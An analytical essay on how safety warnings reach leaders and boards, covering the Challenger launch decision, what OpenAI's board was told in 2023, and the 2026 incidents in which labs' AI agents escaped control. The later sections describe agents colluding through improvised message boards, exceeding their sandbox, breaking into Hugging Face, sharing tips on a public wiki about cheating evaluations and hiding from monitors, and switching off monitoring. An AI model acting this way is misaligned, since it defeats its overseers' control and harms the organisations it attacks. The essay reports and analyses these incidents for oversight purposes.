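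The 0.8 is only an illustration, and treating the two routes as independent may overstate the benefit of having both, because both may start with the same tester. If the only uncertain step on the direct line is whether she speaks up, and the chain begins with that same step, the chain can never deliver a warning that the direct line has missed. The chance that a warning gets through is then 80 percent, the same as with the direct line alone.

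Launch pressure can also weaken both routes at once. Suppose each handover works 95 percent of the time in quiet weeks and 65 percent of the time in the weeks before a launch. If half of all weeks are quiet and half are pre-launch, the average is still 80 percent. With both routes in place, a warning gets through 99 percent of the time in quiet weeks but only 71 percent of the time before a launch, when the board most needs it.

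In this arithmetic, a warning also either reaches the board or is lost. A warning that reaches the board as a note about improved test infrastructure would therefore count as delivered.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The inquiry obtained charts, memos and sworn testimony from almost every level of the organisation, so outsiders can trace the warning about the O-rings in far more detail than most warnings.

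Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book on the decision to launch Challenger, which was published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Two of her ideas are now standard in research on accidents. Normalisation of deviance means that people come to accept as normal something that once would have alarmed them. Structural secrecy means that the way an organisation divides its work and information keeps people from understanding a danger, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

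The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains plenty of evidence for both. The engineers had not expected gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, they calculated how much damage a ring could survive and treated anything below that as acceptable. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a different joint of the booster lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in a recent prediction, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be addressed before each flight, but then waived it for six flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe landing made the next risk look smaller.

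The information also lost detail as it moved up. After a cold launch in January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing on the seals, which noted that low temperatures made gas leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that nine days after the date on that briefing, the top-level review received a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

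Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, was between Marshall and headquarters in the reporting chain but also missed other signs. The boosters' managers did not classify O-ring damage as an anomaly, so it never entered the tracking system that would have alerted him to it. Headquarters and Marshall handled funding for redesigned joints directly with each other, so he did not see the budget request either. These arrangements may have looked sensible to the people who set them up.

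Vaughan drew her ideas from Challenger, so the accident is more useful as an illustration of them than as a test. It is a fairer test of the research on silence and reporting, which did not originate with Challenger.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, heard that the launch temperature could be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees, had produced some of the worst leaks. The engineers arranged a teleconference with NASA for that evening. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. He later compared it to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

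Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. He later acknowledged that he may have spoken of having to wait until April.

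Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment, but Mulloy denied directing one. During the break, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one on the line spoke up.

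The MUM effect explains little of this. The engineers gave their company's most important customer news it did not want, and they argued for hours. They fell silent only after they had lost the argument. Boisjoly testified that he saw no point in doing more, which is similar to what employees told Milliken and her colleagues. Engineers' silence before that night also mattered. In December, the month before the launch, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, had come to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

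NASA's normal reporting chain ran from Mulloy to Reinartz to Aldrich to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. Testimony to the Rogers Commission shows how far up the chain the objection went.

| Official | What he had heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager | The engineers' case and Thiokol's reversal |
| Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager | The same, and he chose not to take it further |
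| William Lucas, director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | That some at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 degrees, and that the issue was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich, program manager | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Around 11:30 that night, minutes after the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals an issue for his own level of management to handle, and one that Thiokol and Marshall had already settled.

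NASA also had something like a direct line. That afternoon, its managers had asked everyone on the launch team to call if a problem arose. But the people best placed to call about the seals had just decided that the seals were not a problem, so this second route failed for the same reason as the first.

### When leaders hear the warning and discount it

The Rogers Commission concluded that the officials responsible for the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would not have launched, and Lucas that he would have objected, but they said this after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

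Another explanation for many disasters is that leaders get the warning and decide it isn't serious enough to act on. The House Committee on Science and Technology leaned toward this explanation after its own 1986 inquiry into the Challenger accident. It blamed poor communication less than years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

Some of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports the committee. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on every case of O-ring damage. The commission found that the briefing contained enough to require a fix before the next flight, yet the shuttle kept flying. But the briefing also included advice that it was safe to continue.

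On the morning of the launch, Aldrich himself heard a warning from Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter. Rockwell worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the vehicle, and its representative told him that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich's own engineers disagreed, and he went ahead. Rockwell's executives believed they had opposed the launch, while NASA's officials had heard no clear objection. The ice did not cause the accident, but Aldrich's decision makes it less certain that he would have stopped the launch if someone had told him about the seals.

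Leaders sometimes have understandable reasons to discount a warning. Thiokol's engineers could not say how likely the seals were to fail in the cold, and one of the flights with a leak had taken off at 75 degrees. That flight became much weaker evidence against the warning once investigators included the flights without damage. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The records needed for this comparison already existed, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had made it.

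Both explanations apply to Challenger, at different levels. Mulloy heard the warning and discounted it, and because he discounted it, Aldrich never heard it. Discounting can also produce silence later, since employees who see a warning go nowhere are less likely to offer the next one. An investigator therefore has to ask about one decision-maker at a time. A few kinds of evidence would help:

- **The wording each person received, with dates.** If an executive had the tester's original message and the board had a milder summary, the executive discounted the warning and the board was a victim of filtering. The same comparison would be needed for any warnings that reached OpenAI's executives before July 2026.
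- **What the recipient did next.** A director who asks for the test data and then approves the launch has considered the warning. One who asks nothing may not have recognised it as a warning.
- **Decisions after a new channel opens.** If filtering was the main problem, more original warnings should reach the board and more of its decisions should change. If discounting was, the board will hear more and decide much as before.
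- **Warnings that worked.** Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they rarely record the times a leader heard a similar warning and stopped. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often leaders discount what they hear.
- **The same papers read without hindsight.** Researchers could give the original documents to experienced managers who do not know the outcome. If most of them would also have gone ahead, a better channel alone would probably not have changed the decision.

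## What OpenAI's directors were told, and by whom

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Outsiders know more about what these directors were told, and by whom, than they do for any other AI lab's board, largely because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. What the board had been told was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty, so former directors and executives had to answer questions about it under oath.

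Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a podcast interview or an anonymous quotation because opposing lawyers can test it. But it still reflects what people remembered or chose to stress years later, and most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose.

The board had six members when it dismissed Altman. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

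### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2024 podcast interview, former director Toner said publicly for the first time that she had learned of the release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots of the product and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Toner had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

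Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave similar testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". The newspaper says this happened in the run-up to the launch, which would be hard to reconcile with directors learning of it from Twitter, but she could equally have been describing a complaint made afterwards. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

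An executive could have left ChatGPT off the board's agenda without meaning to hide it. Developers could already use GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI presented the chatbot as a research preview. Toner's broader claim is more serious, because directors who are used to hearing little cannot tell an accidental omission from a decision to withhold information. That claim depends on what happened in other cases.

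### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board approved it, and that OpenAI's outside directors heard about this from an employee, not from Altman. A press account is weaker evidence than testimony, but if this one is accurate, the board learned of a skipped safety review by luck.

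The better-documented dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

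Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different version when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about how nonprofits should be run. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

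If Murati was describing the same model, as seems likely, her testimony contradicts the assumption that OpenAI released it without a review. The complaint, still a serious one, would then be that Altman misled a senior colleague about what the lawyers had said, and that she caught it. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, gave an opinion on assumed facts and did not claim to know what had happened. He also said that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable, and that opinion doesn't depend on whether the DSB reviewed the model.

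Murati's testimony concerns what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. They heard about the dispute from Sutskever.

### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo about Altman. He explained its origin in sworn testimony on October 1, 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had already told the three about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

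Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he knew of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear." He sent it in a self-deleting email because he was worried about a leak. He also wrote a similar memo complaining about Brockman, the only other director he left out.

In court in May 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. In his deposition, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it had not been feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In economic models of friendly boards, friendliness encourages the chief executive to share information. Sutskever's testimony suggests that it can discourage others from doing so, because an executive with a complaint about the chief executive will not take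 it to the chief executive's friends.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where his claims came from and what he had done to check them.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion about the DSB | Screenshots from Murati | Kwon |
| Y Combinator, where Altman had worked earlier, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
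| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material that included Murati's own review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | |

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati and that he had fully believed her. When asked why he had not spoken to the other people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo listed several people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them.

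He said that at the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a DSB review of GPT-4 Turbo, but that in hindsight he had not known. He called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation." He also said he had not since learned facts that changed his view.

The three directors were relying mainly on one executive, Murati, whose account had reached them through the chief scientist. They believed they had a large body of evidence, and his 52 pages of screenshots would impress most directors. Murati's later testimony about Kwon makes that part of the memo more credible because she gave it under oath, but it is still her account. Kwon could have provided independent confirmation in 2023.

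### What the directors came to believe

McCauley's deposition, which the jury also watched, explains why the directors were ready to believe the memo. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described resistance to oversight, lies, repeated crises and complaints from senior staff. The board was also hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

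Toner explained why the board took so long to act on the podcast, so she was not under oath. Hetzner quotes her as saying that whenever a concern came up, Altman could offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation". Each explanation might have satisfied a reasonable director, but after years of them, she said, the four directors who voted to dismiss him concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

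Toner also alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in a deposition that he had discussed her possible removal with Altman and had at one point supported it. He also said he thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. His testimony confirms that Altman talked to another director about removing her, but not that he lied.

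Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra. She could not say what Altman had told the old board, but her concern is still relevant because directors who know little about safety may not notice when a report leaves something out.

### Altman, Taylor and the WilmerHale review

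Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). When Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors. These general answers don't settle whether he misdescribed Kwon's advice or kept ChatGPT from the board.

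Altman's critics also had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, and Murati and Sutskever later founded competing companies. But Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI, because he still held a stake in it and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, was also a witness at the trial. He wasn't a director during the events in question, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what the old board heard. His main contribution was to commission a review of the dismissal. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that he and Larry Summers, another new director, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm looked at more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

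In March 2024 Taylor said that the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings the same day. It helps Altman in some respects and the former directors in others:

- A breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.
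- The old board's public statement was an accurate account of its decision and its reasons.
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary does not state whether Altman misled the directors. Its finding that they described their reasons accurately means that they had lost trust in him, but not that they were right to. OpenAI wrote and published the summary itself, and it does not describe ChatGPT's launch or the GPT-4 Turbo dispute.

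Trust and product safety are also less distinct than they look. A board that doubts its chief executive's word about whether a model needs a safety review has a trust problem. If it has no other way to find out, it also has a safety problem, even if the model is harmless.

The trial did not resolve any of this. On May 18, 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, and the case ended before the jury could consider the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might have left open who told the directors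 what, because it would have concerned whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him.

### An intrusion the board did hear about

OpenAI's executives did tell the board about some problems, including a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), summarising a New York Times report based on two unnamed sources, says executives told employees and the board at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell federal law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

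OpenAI confirmed that it had told the board about the hack, and nobody disputes this. The public learned of it from the newspaper in July 2024, some fifteen months after the directors did. The information gap was between the company and people outside it. The FBI might have agreed that the hacker was acting alone, but OpenAI's executives made that judgement without the FBI's information about foreign hackers.

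It is less clear how much the hacker learned. Reuters reported in a November 2026 investigation, carried by The Indian Express, that he took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both could be true if employees had discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the company was underestimating foreign spies. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters, and after the intrusion he shared it with some directors. His warning reached the board without passing through Altman, and it challenged the executives' view of how serious the threat was.

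OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He has said publicly that the memo was a major reason. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) notes that the company denied any connection with the memo, and that The Information had reported that he was fired for allegedly leaking to journalists.

The order of events does not prove who is right, because OpenAI could have had a separate reason to dismiss him. But his colleagues could see that he had written to the directors about security and lost his job the following year. Whatever OpenAI's reason was, they might well have decided not to write to the board themselves.

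### Warnings that changed little

Even earlier, before ChatGPT's launch, staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and its board, five people told Reuters. The staff argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of the staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

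If this is accurate, the warnings did reach the board, and the more likely problem is that leaders discounted them, as NASA's managers discounted the damaged seals. The evidence for that is thin, though, because the sources are anonymous and complain mainly about management. They don't say which directors heard the warnings or what those directors asked for afterwards, and a board can press for changes that executives then fail to make.

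OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. It hired its current chief information security officer in October 2024, and it says its most sensitive code is now in separate repositories with strict access controls. But some changes came late. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including its test sandboxes, though the company says it now does. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

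### Relying on one executive

Even before anyone wrote a memo, the old board had a problem: Altman was the directors' main source of information, and he was also the person they were supposed to oversee. While they trusted him, they took missing facts for accidental omissions, and once they stopped trusting him, they could not easily check anything he had told them. They otherwise learned things irregularly, through Twitter, a conversation with an employee, or a researcher willing to write to them directly. OpenAI created an anonymous reporting hotline only in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review.

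Gathering evidence privately was understandable. The directors had a duty to act on warnings, so they could hardly ignore Sutskever, and if he was right about Altman, an open inquiry might have failed. But secrecy made the evidence harder to test. A call to Kwon could have confirmed or undermined one of the memo's central claims, but it could also have alerted Altman. Sutskever said the idea simply hadn't occurred to him, and he testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

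Secrecy also left the directors without support. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, but they threatened to leave en masse. At a meeting with the board, executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Murati had told the directors a good deal about Altman and supplied most of the screenshots, and they made her interim chief executive, but they had not learned that she would oppose his dismissal. In her testimony, she criticised the decision and said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

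The directors could have hired a law firm before they dismissed Altman, instead of leaving their successors to hire WilmerHale afterwards. WilmerHale's review took three months, and Altman would have found out about a similar inquiry almost at once, so the board might have had to put him on leave until it ended. That would also have caused turmoil, but the directors would have had interviews with Kwon and Lightcap, and Altman's answers, before making a decision they could not easily reverse.

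A board can avoid most of this by routinely talking to people below the chief executive. The committee under Zico Kolter, which he testified has delayed releases, has a better basis for this than the directors had in 2023. If directors speak to the general counsel and the head of safety every month, they can ask whether a model needs a review without making anyone suspect a plot.

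## Who was told, and when, in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI's agents also took over a public wiki. The table shows when each audience learned of each incident. "Not public" means that the accounts cited below don't give the date.

| Incident | Event | First internal notice | Recognition of its meaning | Board or committee | Affected party | Regulator | Public |
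|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | About May 26, when staff saw agents' messages | July 20 | By July 24 | July 20 | EU AI Office, date not public | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | About two months, into June | By June, on outside researchers' evidence | Not public | Not public | Not public | European Commission, by September 7 | By September 7 |
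| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | A month after OpenAI discovered it | Not public | By September 23 |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini test | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | After nearly two months |
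| Meta's test | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | By September |

Only the Hugging Face row has a date in the board column, and that is just the date by which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must have known. That row is the fullest because OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The table can't be used to rank the companies, because a lab that publishes nothing leaves no dates to criticise. The table also omits most of the 80 or more times that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI admits losing control of its agents.

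### Two months of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the most detailed chronology. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software. In the first note, an agent asked whether another agent had a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The report does not identify the team or record whom it told.

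The messages may have looked harmless. In a separate August post, OpenAI said it keeps most agents apart during training but lets some delegate work to other agents and talk to them. A researcher who saw agents exchanging notes could have assumed they were allowed to. The internet access is harder to dismiss as harmless, because blocking it is one of the main reasons to have a sandbox.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the software service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI gives no reason. A test of hacking ability should produce activity that looks like hacking, so the responders may have thought the alert was expected. The agents had gained administrator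 access to the service the day before, but it is unclear whether the responders knew.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked the service out. The next day responders found accounts and scripts that no employee had authorised, which meant an intruder had administrator control. The responders took the service offline. On July 6 OpenAI launched a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time.

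If the responders recognised the message board on June 27, their leaders still had not understood what it was nine days later. But OpenAI's wording could also mean that its investigators only worked out afterwards what the responders had been looking at.

JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within a day or so. Security teams have a routine for confirming software flaws, telling the maker and fixing them. OpenAI seems to have had no such routine for agents that cooperate without permission. It now concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

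This could explain the decision to resume testing, although OpenAI has not named the person who made it. A leader who knew only about a flaw in the service, since patched, had a fair reason to restart. Knowing that agents had also been working together for weeks to get around their restrictions would have given that leader a much better reason to wait.

### How OpenAI connected the attack to its agents

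The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its own data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's network, and about five and a half hours later responders began shutting down the evaluation. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, so they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on July 21.

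The activity that triggered the July 19 alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have still thought of itself as a customer until Hugging Face's investigators followed up on the server name.

The California Attorney General's office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report gives its own monitoring more of the credit for the discovery. By both accounts, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening.

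The public learned about the message board even later, when OpenAI first disclosed it on August 5 at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

### How long OpenAI took

A disclosure interval is the time between when a company first learns of an event and when it tells a given audience. For the Hugging Face attack, the length of that interval depends heavily on what counts as first learning of it.

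| Starting point | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face (July 20) | Days until OpenAI told the public (July 21) |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: a team sees the messages and the internet access | 55 | 56 |
| June 27: responders advise against stopping | 23 | 24 |
| July 5: responders find an intruder with administrator control | 15 | 16 |
| July 19: the alert that led to the discovery | 1 | 2 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 0 | 1 |

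The bottom two rows are the fairer test of how candid OpenAI was with Hugging Face, because the break-in happened in July and staff could not have reported it in May. OpenAI did well on those rows. The upper rows show how quickly a warning reached someone who understood it. Of the 55 days in the first row, 54 passed before the July 19 alert, so nearly all of the delay was inside OpenAI.

As of July 6, the leaders responsible for incident response had gone 41 days without understanding what the agents had been doing. The public learned about the message board after 71 days.

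Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the weekend of the attack. By OpenAI's dates, the gap was nine days, from July 11 to July 20. During that time Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't know either until the last day, so the gap doesn't measure how long OpenAI kept quiet.

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff might have prevented the attack by stopping the evaluation and telling their leaders why, but only if somebody had also worked out what the agents were doing. When OpenAI briefly stopped its cyber evaluations in July, it resumed them without understanding the problem.

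### The German wiki

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened in the Hugging Face incident, but it disclosed the incident quickly. Some of its employees seem to have understood the German wiki incident well before the company said anything about it.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents spent roughly two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming wiki that anyone can edit. They used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

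The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the site. This is good circumstantial evidence that some employees knew, but not that any executive or director did. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them, but that denial doesn't cover executives.

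OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had found out. If it knew by June, as the researchers suggest, the public found out more than two months after OpenAI did.

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. If OpenAI sent the report before that refusal, it was withholding facts from Congress that it had already given to a regulator. Otherwise, neither Congress nor the Commission knew at the time. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date it sent the report, although a letter from two members of Congress does not legally oblige it to answer.

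### Medicare and the other labs

The time to disclosure is clearest for the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI e-mailed the Australian government a month after discovering it. The exact dates are harder to find, but according to a Fortune article they cite, the breach was in the news by September 23.

The breaches by Anthropic's models became public on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests went back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest tests and disclosure. Anthropic may have known about the breaches for much less time than that. OpenAI's announcement could have led other labs to search their old logs, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

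Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models got into other organisations' systems after being accidentally left without a sandbox. Little is known about the Meta incident except that it was public by September, when the critics wrote their report.

The Gemini test involved an extra organization, because an outside lab was running it. That lab may have known about the break-ins before Google did, and somebody had to decide whether the lab or Google would tell the three companies. Neither the decision nor its date is public.

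### The employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They did so in e-mails seen by The New York Times, whose reporters Frenkel, Volz and Freedman write in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives ignored the two employees. A summary printed with the article in The Straits Times attributes this to release deadlines. It also includes OpenAI's response that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

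The warning concerned monitoring, which later went wrong. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

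The two employees gave a clear warning. If the Times is right, it reached people who could act on it, and they discounted it. The board could have reviewed the decision of an executive who asked how much extra monitoring would cost and then refused it, but an executive who never answered left no decision to review. It is not known whether any director saw the e-mails.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

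OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later, which is why press reports describe a one-week investigation.
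- The researchers studied what the agents did. The earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
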